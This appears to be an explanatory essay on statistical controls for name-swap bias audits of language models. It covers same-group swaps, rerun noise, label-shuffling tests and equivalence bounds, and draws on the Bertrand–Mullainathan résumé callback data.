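# Same-group name swaps as the baseline for demographic audits of language models

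## What a name-swap audit measures and why it needs a control

A name-swap audit tests whether a language model treats people differently by race or gender. The auditor takes a text that calls for a decision, such as a job application or a patient's notes, changes only the person's name, and compares the model's outputs. Economists developed the method to study employers, sending them matching résumés under different names. Researchers have since applied it to models that score applicants, recommend credit or triage emergency patients.

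A name can suggest a person's race or gender without stating it. Auditors therefore keep a *name pool* for each demographic group, a list of names that readers tend to associate with, say, Black women or White men. A *cross-group swap* replaces a name with one from another group's pool. If the output changes, the model may have responded to race or gender, but outputs also change for other reasons, and an auditor needs a control to measure how often.

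### One case file, four possible causes

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) includes a typical case file. Police have arrested James Smith, a 28-year-old accountant with a clean record, for possessing two grams of marijuana. The model must recommend a diversion program, probation or incarceration. A second version changes only the man's name, to Jamal Washington. If a model recommends diversion for Smith and probation for Washington, at least four things could have caused the difference.

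The model may have given a different answer only because it was run again. Language models usually draw each word at random from a set of likely candidates, so the Smith file alone can yield diversion once and probation the next time. This is *rerun noise*. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it by running sixteen invented patient cases, unchanged, ten times each through a clinical agent, a model that makes a chain of decisions about one patient. The decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Auditors often try to get a fixed answer by setting the temperature, the parameter that governs the random draw, to zero. That setting removed the noise from three of the four models run on a local machine, but a model on a commercial provider's servers still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons.

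Or the model may be sensitive to any edit, whatever the edit means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence without altering its meaning or the patient's gender, the model changed 14.1%. The gap between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. They argue that nobody can edit a single variable in a text, because replacing a word also alters the grammar around it and the statistics of the word fragments that the model processes, and any of these changes can tip a close decision.

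The particular name can also matter, apart from the group it signals. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, submitted six acute-pain cases under sixteen names, two for each combination of four races and two sexes, with White men as the reference. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave Greg Baker, one of the two White men, the lowest average pain rating of all sixteen. Patients from the seven other groups scored 0.133 points higher than he did on a ten-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. These differences are tiny, and no group difference in that part of the study remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Still, an auditor who used only Greg Baker would have found consistently lower ratings for White men, while using only Todd Walsh would have shown almost no difference.

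The auditor wants to find a response to the group, meaning a tendency that holds across Jamal, DeShawn and other names from one pool when the auditor compares them with James, Greg and Todd from another. A single cross-group swap mixes this response with everything else that affects the output.

### What each control removes

A control repeats the test with a smaller edit, swapping one name for another from the same group. Anything that changes the answer in this control can also change it in a cross-group swap, so comparing the two accounts for those effects.

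| Test | What the auditor changes | What can move the answer | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | Nothing | Rerun noise | Any edit, the particular name, the group |
| Same-group swap | James Smith becomes Todd Walsh | Rerun noise, the edit, the particular name | The group |
| Paraphrase | The wording; the name stays | Rerun noise, the edit | The particular name, the group |
| Cross-group swap | James Smith becomes Jamal Washington | All four | Nothing |

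The minimum control is to run the same text again, and Young and Matthews complain that few auditors do it. In their pain audit, Mistral's Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about a strong opioid in 16.0% of reruns under the same name. When the name signalled another group and the random draw also differed, it changed its decision in 18.9%. Without the rerun figure, a reader would attribute the whole 18.9% to demographics. The remaining 2.9 percentage points could come from the edit, the names or the groups, and more reruns would not separate these causes.

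A *same-group swap* replaces a name with another from the same pool. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, both from the pool for Black women. A same-group swap changes the same place in the text as a cross-group swap and inserts the same kind of word. Of the three controls, only this one can reveal effects specific to individual names.

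The *paraphrase baseline* is the change in output that follows from rewording a text without changing its meaning. It measures sensitivity to edits in general, but because the name stays the same, it cannot show whether a model treats Greg Baker differently from Todd Walsh. Rewording a whole paragraph may also change the output far more than a new first name would, so Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed about the same fraction of the text as the name swap did.

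A single same-group swap yields one number, which may be large or small by chance. With several names in each pool, an auditor can build a *null distribution*, the range of differences to expect if group membership had no effect. One method is *label shuffling*, in which the auditor randomly reassigns the group labels among the names, recomputes the difference between the "groups", and repeats this many times. If the real difference is well outside the range of the shuffled ones, the particular choice of names probably doesn't explain it.

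A control guards against false alarms, but an audit can also be too weak to detect real discrimination. A *positive control* checks whether the audit can detect a difference that the auditor already knows about or has planted. For example, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) planted disparities of known size in patient rankings and checked that its analysis recovered them.

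### How far a same-group swap resembles a placebo

Auditors also call a same-group swap a *placebo swap*. In a drug trial, some patients take a pill that looks like the medicine but lacks the active ingredient. They get the same attention and have the same expectations as the other patients, and some would have recovered anyway, so researchers credit the drug only with the improvement beyond theirs. In a name-swap audit, the group that a name signals corresponds to the active ingredient. A placebo swap changes the name but keeps the group the same.

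The analogy breaks down because a name, unlike a sugar pill, is never close to inert. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names carry associations beyond race and gender, such as social class and how foreign the name sounds. Keisha and Aaliyah may differ in these associations, and a model may respond to the difference. A same-group swap can therefore change more decisions than a rerun does, even if the model ignores race. These changes may also be harmful, since a model that marks down the more foreign-sounding of two Hispanic names may be discriminating within the group.

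Auditors who insert explicit labels instead of names can use a control that is closer to a placebo. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses the word "standing" as a control where the test uses "White" or "Black". On a selection task with five models, "Black" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102, and "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Subtracting the control's shift gives an adjusted shift of 0.110 for "Black". A name-swap audit can't use a neutral word this way, because any word put in the name's place becomes the person's name. Yang and colleagues also liken a paraphrase to a placebo, but a paraphrase changes the text in a different way than a name swap does.

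### Flips and gaps

Auditors summarize their comparisons with two measures that often give conflicting results. The *flip rate* is the share of paired cases in which the decision changes, in either direction. The *signed gap* is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, with a sign that shows which group did better.

In a hypothetical audit, a model screens 100 job applications, each submitted once under a White man's name and once under a Black man's. Twenty get an interview only under the White name, another 20 only under the Black name, and the remaining 60 get the same answer both times. The flip rate is 40% and the signed gap is zero. A second model changes its answer on just six applications, each time in favor of the White name. Its flip rate is 6%, but the Black names get six fewer interviews per hundred applications. Ranking the two models by flip rate would make the first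 look more biased, although only the second favors one group overall.

The triage audit produced a result close to the first case. Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 emergency files, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super assigned a different urgency level in 43.8% of the pairs. But the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points, and the flips slightly disfavored the male versions. When the auditors removed name, age and gender, leaving the two files in each pair nearly identical, the model still assigned different levels in 63.5% of pairs. Most of the instability is therefore very unlikely to be due to gender.

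A signed gap can also miss differences in treatment because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, opposite effects can cancel. A model that favors women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs may show no gap overall. They also derive a formula that implies small effects barely change the flip rate. If a model answers yes to a given text half the time, two runs of that text will disagree half the time. If another name raises the chance of a yes to 60%, the two versions will still disagree half the time, although one group now receives ten more approvals per hundred. So a flip rate no higher than its control does not establish equal treatment.

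### The controls in *When Names Change Verdicts*

Basu and Chakraborty open their paper with a hiring system that recommends James Smith and rejects Jamal Washington on identical résumés. They conclude that the decision depends on a feature that should be irrelevant. One pair of answers doesn't establish this, since rerun noise alone could produce the difference, but their study is more careful than the example.

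The benchmark contains 3,000 short case descriptions in ten fields, from sentencing to customer service. A third of them test demographic swaps, mainly of names. The others change the prestige of a source (a Harvard study becomes a community college study) or the framing of a fact (95% survived becomes 5% died). Basu and Chakraborty ran eleven models in February 2026 at a temperature of 0.1 or below. The headline results come from only about 300 cases that each model decided directly, of which roughly 100 were demographic. Demographic swaps flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, prestige swaps 5.8% and framing swaps 5.0%.

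As a control, Basu and Chakraborty built 300 pairs that differ only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial". These flipped about 5% of the time, a baseline that includes both rerun noise and sensitivity to small edits. No field had a demographic flip rate above 4.7%, so demographic swaps flipped decisions no more often than the control edits did. Basu and Chakraborty report this and interpret it as a sign that safeguards against demographic bias mostly work. But the abstract presents the 2.2% demographic flip rate as "demographic bias", and the title is about names that change verdicts. The average flip rates for prestige and framing are barely above 5%. The strong results are in finance, where prestige swaps flipped 22.6% of decisions and framing swaps 20.4%.

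Basu and Chakraborty describe no rerun of identical text and no same-group swap. If the demographic rate had risen above 5%, they could not have told whether the model was responding to the name Jamal Washington or to Black men. Oddly, changing names flipped fewer decisions than changing commas and synonyms did. Perhaps 5% is too high a threshold for a name edit. If so, a same-group baseline might be lower, and the demographic rate could slightly exceed it.

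Two further checks help less than they seem to. The first compares each targeted swap with twenty random word substitutions and computes a "win rate", the share of cases in which the targeted swap flips the decision more often than the random ones do on average. Basu and Chakraborty require a win rate above 55%, but no field in the direct test could have reached it. Only a case that flips can count as a win, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate, which was at most 23% in every field. They report no win rates. The second check examines the reasons the models wrote for all 140 flipped decisions. In 80% of them, the reasons for the two answers diverged, and Basu and Chakraborty class these flips as genuine bias rather than noise. But rerunning the same text can change both the verdict and the reasons, so divergent reasons don't identify the cause.

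The highest demographic flip rate comes from 200 pairs that Basu and Chakraborty built from real criminal records in data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. GPT-5.2 flipped on 7.5% of them. The 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 12.0%, includes the 5% baseline, and that baseline comes from different texts. The flip rate also doesn't show whether the model treated Black defendants more harshly, White defendants more harshly, or neither. The auditors could have tested whether 7.5% is high for these files by submitting each one again under another name from the same pool as the original name.

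## Calculating the baseline from names of the same group

An auditor can resubmit a file under a second name from the same group and use the change in output as a baseline for cross-group swaps. The same data can appear to show no effect or a strong one, depending on whether the auditor compares the size or the direction of the changes, and whether the auditor treats each name or each output as one observation. A small hypothetical audit illustrates how these choices affect the result.

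A model scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The auditor puts each of eight first names, four from group A's pool and four from group B's, on the same 100 applications and averages each name's scores.

| Group | Average score of each name | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 68, 70, 71, 75 | 71 |
| B | 66, 69, 70, 71 | 69 |

The signed gap is 2 points in favor of group A. Differences in application strength can't explain it, because every name goes on every application. In one part of their hiring audit, Vohra and Ravikiran did not pair every application with both groups' names, and applications with Black names received an average rating of 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. In the main part, where they did, both groups averaged 3.18.

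### Unsigned differences and small gaps

One baseline is the average absolute difference in score between two names from the same group. The four A names form six pairs, and the four B names form another six. Scores in these twelve pairs differ by 3.2 points on average, compared with 2.9 points in the sixteen pairs that join an A name to a B name. Swapping names across groups therefore changes the score slightly less than swapping them within a group, even though A names score two points higher on average. An auditor who used only this comparison would conclude that the group has no effect beyond the model's ordinary sensitivity to names.

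The algebra is easiest with squared differences. Suppose the two groups' true averages differ by d, and the names in each group vary around their own average with variance s². When the auditor compares two names from the same group, the group average cancels, so the expected squared difference is the sum of the two names' variances, 2s². When the names come from different groups, the difference between them also includes d. Squaring it adds d² and a cross term, which averages to zero because the names' deviations from their group averages do. The expected squared difference is therefore 2s² + d².

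With s = 3 and d = 2, the two values are 18 and 22, so the typical size of a change (the square root) rises only from 4.2 to 4.7 points. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, the values are 18 and 19. Halving the gap halves the signed measure but cuts the excess in the squared measure to a quarter, so the squared measure barely registers small gaps. Rerun noise would add the same amount to both values and make the excess even harder to detect.

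In the invented audit, the squared differences average 13.3 within groups and 14.0 across them, an excess of 0.7. The observed gap is 2, so its square is 4. With only four names per group, the variation among names is expected to add 3.3 to that square by chance, and subtracting it leaves the same 0.7.

Flip rates follow the same rule. If the decisions are independent, the cross-group flip rate exceeds the average same-group rate by the square of the difference in approval rates. In the earlier example, where approvals rise from 50% to 60%, the excess is only one percentage point. Distances between whole output distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, also omit the direction of the difference.

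A same-group baseline can change an audit's conclusion. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. They used 100 first names for each of four race and gender groups and counted how often changing the name on a highly ranked résumé moved it out of the top positions. For the top five positions, this happened in nearly half of cases. They then swapped names within groups, matching names by their frequency in a large collection of web and other text, and found very similar rates. They took this as a sign that some of the unfairness comes from general brittleness.

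That reading is fair for an unsigned measure, which could hardly have revealed a modest group effect amid so much instability. But the same audit split the swaps by direction. With Mistral's embedding model, 63% of top-five résumés dropped out of the top five when a female name replaced a male one, compared with 28% when a male name replaced a female one. General sensitivity to names would raise both figures about equally, so the asymmetry points to a preference for male names. The other three models leaned toward female names.

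The baseline must also be the same kind of statistic as the measure it is compared with. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used mismatched statistics in an early draft of *AgentFairBench* and then published a correction. They had submitted each invented profile under names from six race and gender groups and subtracted the lowest score from the highest. They divided this range by the average difference between two runs of the same text, got about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. But the range of six draws is, on average, wider than the difference between two, even when all the draws come from the same distribution. For normally distributed noise the ratio is 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two. An auditor who reports the range across six groups needs a baseline range across six sets of outputs that differ only by noise.

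### Shuffling the labels

The signed gap avoids the squaring problem, but it needs its own baseline because a 2-point gap might arise just from how eight ordinary names happened to be divided into two groups. Label shuffling tests this by recalculating the gap for every other way of dividing them.

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight names carry the label A, and the 70 resulting gaps form the null distribution.

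| Size of gap (points) | Relabellings with A ahead | Relabellings with B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 (tied) | – |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2 |

A 2-point gap is unremarkable for these eight names, since 15 of the 70 relabellings, including the real one, put A ahead by at least that much. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large when labels carry no information. If the auditor predicted in advance that A would do better, it is 15/70, or 0.21. Without that prediction, gaps of this size in either direction count, and the p-value is 30/70, or 0.43.

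The name that scored 75 is in group A in all fifteen relabellings. If the auditor drops that name, the gap falls from 2 points to 0.67, so one unusual name produces most of the difference. The auditor can't tell from the scores whether such names are more common in group A's full pool.

The p-value should count shuffles that tie the observed gap of 2. Counting only larger gaps would give 10/70 and make the result look stronger than it is. The statistic must also be able to change when the labels are shuffled. The difference between the highest and lowest of the eight scores is 9 points however the auditor labels the names, so a shuffle test on it always gives a p-value of 1. Morla and colleagues point out that their six-version spread has this flaw, and they test the range of the group averages instead.

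When the pools are too large to list every relabelling, the auditor draws a random sample. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the right p-value is then essentially (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of relabellings drawn and b is the number that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The 1 is added because the real labelling is also one of the possibilities, so the p-value can never be zero. If none of 999 random relabellings reaches the observed gap, the p-value is 0.001, whereas the simpler formula b/m would give zero.

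The difference can matter when an audit combines many tests. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, runs 5,000 shuffles for each job, and uses the share of shuffles with a larger difference as the p-value. It then combines the jobs by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. A single p-value of zero would make the combined p-value zero, while a p-value of 1/5,001 would not.

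### What exchangeability assumes

Label shuffling tests the hypothesis that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that moving them among the names would leave their joint probability unchanged. Under this hypothesis, no score is more likely to belong to an A name than to a B name. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats permutation tests in general as tests of exchangeability.

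The arithmetic goes back to an experiment by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) reexamines. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served the eight in random order. There are again 70 possible arrangements, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying all four milk-first cups. Because Fisher randomized the order, that probability holds whatever habits the guesser has.

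An auditor has no such guarantee, because nobody can decide at random whether Jamal is a Black name or a White one. The auditor has to assume that, if the model ignored the group, the two pools would behave like samples from a single population of names. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the term "permutation test" for tests that rely on this kind of sampling assumption and call Fisher's test a "randomization test".

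The assumption can fail even when a model does not respond to race or gender. Names in one pool may be rarer, or may signal a lower social class. Language models also split names into fragments called tokens, and An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that White and male names are more often a single token. If the number of tokens affects the score, the pools will differ and the shuffling test may reject the null hypothesis. A low p-value therefore shows that the pools differ systematically, but not why. Matching the pools on name frequency and number of tokens before the audit removes some of the other explanations.

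Exchangeability also requires the scores of A names and B names to have the same spread, not just the same average, because shuffling mixes the two pools. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, show that a shuffled difference in averages can be badly misleading when the spreads and the group sizes both differ. Suppose one pool has five names with a standard deviation of 6 points and the other has forty with a standard deviation of 2. The true standard error of the gap is about 2.7 points, but the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of only about 1.3, so an ordinary gap will often look extreme. In large samples the problem disappears if the pools are the same size, which is a good reason to make them equal. Otherwise the auditor can divide every gap, real or shuffled, by its own estimated standard error before comparing them.

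### Names as the unit of evidence

The invented audit has 800 scores, one for each name on each application. Shuffling the labels over the eight name averages gave a p-value of 0.43. Suppose the auditor instead shuffles the labels over all 800 scores, and that each name's scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 6 after adjusting for application quality. Shuffled gaps would then rarely exceed 1 point, and the real gap of 2 would have a p-value of about 0.00001.

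The small p-value shows that these four A names really do score higher than these four B names, and that rerunning the audit with the same eight names would give a similar gap. It doesn't show that other names from the two pools would give one. When the auditor shuffles over outputs, one application headed by the name that scored 75 can land in group A while the next lands in group B. This treats the name's high score as separate chance on each application, but the name's advantage applies to all 100. Shuffling over names keeps those 100 scores together. An, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SODAPOP*, shuffled names in this way on an early language model.

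The average of k names has variance s²/k, so the gap between two such averages has variance 2s²/k and standard error s√(2/k). The table uses s = 3. Its last column gives the smallest possible one-sided p-value, which is 1 divided by the number of relabellings.

| Names per group | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1/70 |
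| 5 | 1.9 | 1/252 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1/184,756 |
| 40 | 0.67 | about 1 in 10²³ |

With five names per group, a true gap of 2 points is about as large as its standard error, so most audits of that size would miss it. With forty names per group, the same gap is three standard errors. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring with Indian names, tested every résumé with 40 male and 40 female first names. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the usual 5% level takes about 36 names per group.

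More prompts can't replace more names. If the scores for one name vary from prompt to prompt with standard deviation r, and the auditor uses m prompts per name, the standard error becomes √(2(s² + r²/m)/k). With s = 3, r = 6 and five names per group, the standard error is 4.2 points with one prompt per name, 1.93 with a hundred and 1.90 with a million. Extra prompts average out the variation within each name's scores, including effects that depend on the prompt, such as a name scoring well for accounting jobs and badly for nursing jobs. They don't reduce the stable differences between names, which average out only with more names.

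A large number of rows can hide how few names an audit uses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants across 6,006 job postings, with names from two published lists. With so many pairs, the audit measures the effect of those names precisely, but the uncertainty about Black and White names in general depends on how many names are on the lists. One way to account for that uncertainty is to use a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats names as a random sample, as *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) does with pairs of Japanese names.

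The main positive result in *AgentFairBench* is open to the same doubt. Morla and colleagues tested four models under several prompt styles in hiring, lending and triage, and shuffled the six group labels separately within each profile. After correction for multiple testing, 4 of 34 combinations were significant. All four were in hiring, and in each one White men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. But the statistical model has no term for the individual name, and each group has only five names. One or two low-scoring names among the White men could consistently lower the group's scores across profiles, and this would appear as a group effect in the shuffling test. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate name effects from group effects.

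Their robustness checks don't remove the doubt either. The ordering held up on twelve new profiles, but an effect of the individual names would also reappear on new profiles that used the same small pool of names. They also dropped each of the thirty names in turn, but they recomputed the spread between the six versions, not the order of the group averages. Shuffling whole names between groups would have been a more direct test.

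Small pools also limit what any shuffling test can establish. With three names per group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and the test reaches it only if the auditor predicted the direction and every name in one group scores higher than every name in the other. The pain audit by Young and Matthews had two names for each combination of race and sex, so shuffling names between two of its groups could never give a p-value below 1/6. Even four names per group may be too few. In the invented audit, the largest gap any relabelling can produce is 3.5 points, and four of the 70 relabellings produce it in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.057 with these scores.

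Multiple comparisons make the limit stricter. Six groups form 15 pairs, and dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a threshold of 1/300 for each pair. With five names per group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, so no pair can meet that threshold.

### Comparing flips on the same items

Many audits record decisions instead of scores and report how often a swap flips them. To compare same-group and cross-group flips, the auditor should make both swaps on the same applications, starting from the same original name. Some applications are so close to the cut-off that any edit will flip the decision. If these are more common among the applications used for one kind of swap, the flip rates will differ for that reason alone.

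Suppose the model in the invented audit also decides whom to interview. The auditor takes the 100 applications under one A name and replaces that name with another A name and, separately, with a B name.

| | Cross-group swap flips the decision | Cross-group swap leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-group swap flips the decision | 8 | 4 |
| Same-group swap leaves it | 7 | 81 |

The cross-group flip rate is 15% and the same-group rate is 12%. *McNemar's test* compares them using only the applications where one swap causes a flip and the other doesn't. The 8 that flip both times and the 81 that never flip add the same amount to both rates. Of the remaining 11, 7 flip only in the cross-group swap and 4 only in the same-group swap. If both kinds of swap were equally disruptive, each of the 11 would be equally likely to be a cross-group flip or a same-group flip. Eleven tosses of a fair coin give a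 split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 in 55% of trials, so this audit provides no evidence that cross-group swaps cause extra flips.

A *paired bootstrap* gives a range for the difference between the two flip rates instead of a p-value. The auditor draws 100 applications at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each application together, and recomputes the difference. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap also works with several names per application, unlike the simple form of McNemar's test. In this example, a normal approximation gives an interval of −3.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Treating the two flip rates as coming from separate applications would widen the interval from 13 points to about 19.

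The same procedures work with paraphrases in place of same-group swaps. They improve on a fixed threshold such as the 5% used by Basu and Chakraborty, whose binomial test treats the baseline as a known constant, although it is an estimate and may differ from one field to another.

Even with pairing, a flip rate doesn't show which group a model favors. To test direction, the auditor can count the applications that succeed only under the A name and those that succeed only under the B name, then compare the counts with McNemar's test. In the earlier example of two screening models, the counts were 20 and 20 for the first model and 6 and 0 for the second. The p-values are 1 and 0.03, so the test finds evidence of a directional difference only in the second model, which has the lower flip rate. Pairing also doesn't make up for using few names. If the auditor uses the same three names on all 100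 applications, the results of both McNemar's test and a bootstrap over applications apply only to those names. To draw conclusions about the name pools, the auditor can rotate many names through the applications and resample names as well as applications.

### Testing for equality

The invented audit found no significant gap, but its data don't show that the model treats the groups alike. The pooled standard deviation of the names is 2.6, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval for the gap from −2.5 to 6.5. The scores are compatible with no gap and with a six-point advantage for group A.

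A small or noisy audit will generally fail to reject equality even if the groups differ. Morla and colleagues estimate by simulation that their hiring test, with 24 profiles run twice, would detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of rerun noise in 98% of attempts, but a shift of 0.5 in only 66%. Their null results are therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against moderate ones. An average over many jobs can also hide differences within individual jobs. *Can AI Judge You?* reports no overall evidence that names change scores, but warns that particular combinations of model and job may still show differences.

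To support a claim of equal treatment, the auditor has to start by assuming that the gap is large enough to matter, then find evidence against that assumption. Before seeing the results, the auditor chooses *equivalence bounds*, the largest gap in either direction that would be too small to matter. The auditor then tests two hypotheses, that the true gap is above the upper bound and that it is below the lower one, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the bounds.

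Suppose the bounds are 3 points either way. The 90% interval in the invented audit runs from −1.5 to 5.5, so the auditor can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. Now suppose another audit has 40 names per group, s = 3 and a gap of 1.5 points, which gives a 90% interval from 0.4 to 2.6. The gap is significantly different from zero and also within the bounds, so the auditor has found a real difference that is negligible by the audit's own standard.

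Large audits often find differences that are statistically significant but very small. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares the length of sentences in résumé summaries across eight race and gender groups, shuffling labels within matched sets. The differences are statistically significant, which the paper attributes to the scale of the data, but they are all smaller than 0.71 tokens, which is less than a typical word.

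Choosing the bounds requires a judgment about consequences. One reference point is the four-fifths rule used by US employment regulators, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Morla and colleagues found one combination below that threshold, in which a model advanced 50.0% of applications under White men's names and 64.6% under Black women's, a ratio of 0.77. They note that the rule does not account for sampling error. An equivalence test would require the whole confidence interval for the ratio to be above 0.8.

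Same-group variation is the natural baseline for noise, but it is a poor bound on the acceptable gap between groups. A 2-point gap between groups can matter even if names within a group routinely differ by 3 points, because differences between individual names cancel in a group's average and the gap doesn't. Suppose the interview cut-off is 70 and a borderline application averages 71 with A names and 69 with B names, with both sets of scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. About 63% of A names and 37% of B names clear the cut-off, a ratio of 0.59, which is well below four-fifths.

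## How employers responded to different names of the same race

The economists who sent employers matching résumés recorded how often each name succeeded, so their experiments show how much success rates vary among names of the same race when people make the decisions.

### Callbacks in Boston and Chicago

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés from job-search websites, altered them to disguise their owners, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker set. Most ads received four résumés, two from each set. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They then recorded whether the employer called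 or emailed to arrange an interview.

Bertrand and Mullainathan took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, choosing names that were far more common in one race than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and discarded those that people didn't associate with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are much more common among Black people, but many people don't think of them as Black names. This left nine first names for each combination of race and sex. The surnames also differed by race, with Baker and Walsh on the White list and Jackson and Washington on the Black one. Audits of language models still use names from these lists. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, the two White men are Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, whose first names and surnames all come from the lists.

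Résumés with White names got a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The signed gap is 3.2 percentage points, so White names brought 50% more callbacks. Employers called more White than Black applicants for 111 ads, more Black than White applicants for 46, and equal numbers for the remaining 1,166, nearly always because they called nobody. The four résumés sent for each ad differed in content, so some of the 157 unequal outcomes would have occurred whatever the names. But names were assigned at random, so a split as lopsided as 111 to 46 would be very unlikely if employers had not responded to them.

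### The spread among names of one race

The callback rates for individual names, in percent, vary a good deal within each group.

| White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily 7.9 | Aisha 2.2 | Todd 5.9 | Rasheed 3.0 |
| Anne 8.3 | Keisha 3.8 | Neil 6.6 | Tremayne 4.3 |
| Jill 8.4 | Tamika 5.5 | Geoffrey 6.8 | Kareem 4.7 |
| Allison 9.5 | Lakisha 5.5 | Brett 6.8 | Darnell 4.8 |
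| Laurie 9.7 | Tanisha 5.8 | Brendan 7.7 | Tyrone 5.3 |
| Sarah 9.8 | Latoya 8.4 | Greg 7.8 | Hakim 5.5 |
| Meredith 10.2 | Kenya 8.7 | Matthew 9.0 | Jamal 6.6 |
| Carrie 13.1 | Latonya 9.1 | Jay 13.4 | Leroy 9.4 |
| Kristen 13.1 | Ebony 9.6 | Brad 15.9 | Jermaine 9.6 |

The ranges of callback rates for the two races overlap. Ebony had a higher rate than Emily, Anne, Jill or Allison, and Leroy and Jermaine each had a higher rate than seven of the nine White men's names. The result of a study that used one name per group would therefore have depended heavily on which names it used. Kristen's rate was 10.9 percentage points higher than Aisha's, while Emily's was 1.7 points lower than Ebony's. The two pairs in the paper's title, Emily with Lakisha and Greg with Jamal, give gaps of 2.4 and 1.2 points, both smaller than the overall gap.

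Much of this spread could be chance. Each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on 60 or 70. If the true callback rate is p and a name goes on n résumés, the observed rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Assuming each name within a group went on the same number of résumés, we can compare the spread expected from chance with the observed spread.

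| Group | Résumés per name | Spread expected from chance alone (points) | Observed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 207 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Black women | 210 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| White men | 64 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Black men | 61 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

In three of the four groups, callback rates vary no more than they would by chance if all nine names had the same true rate. Even the ten-point gap between Todd and Brad is about what chance would typically produce between the highest and lowest of nine such names with so few résumés.

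The exception is Black women's names, whose callback rates varied more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02). Subtracting the chance variance leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 1.9 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan used a regression that allowed for correlated outcomes within an ad, and they also rejected equal callback rates only for Black women's names. One rejection in four tests is weak evidence, though, because four tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

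The other three groups also don't provide strong evidence that employers treated same-race names alike. For White women, the data are compatible with a true standard deviation across names as high as 2.5 points, while the racial gap among women is only 3.3 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that a larger sample might reveal a pattern.

The callback gap between races doesn't depend on a few unusual names. It remained significant in an analysis that allowed callbacks to be correlated within each first name. A cruder t-test, which counts each name's callback rate as a single observation, gives a p-value of about 0.005 for women and just under 0.05 for men. The men's result is weaker mainly because their names went on fewer résumés.

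### A larger test with 76 names

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to about 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, most of them in the Fortune 500. They planned to send each job eight applications, in four pairs of one Black and one White name. For each combination of race and sex, they kept the nine first names from the earlier study and added ten more, for a total of 76. They found most of the new names by searching North Carolina speeding tickets for common names that belong to one race in over 90% of cases.

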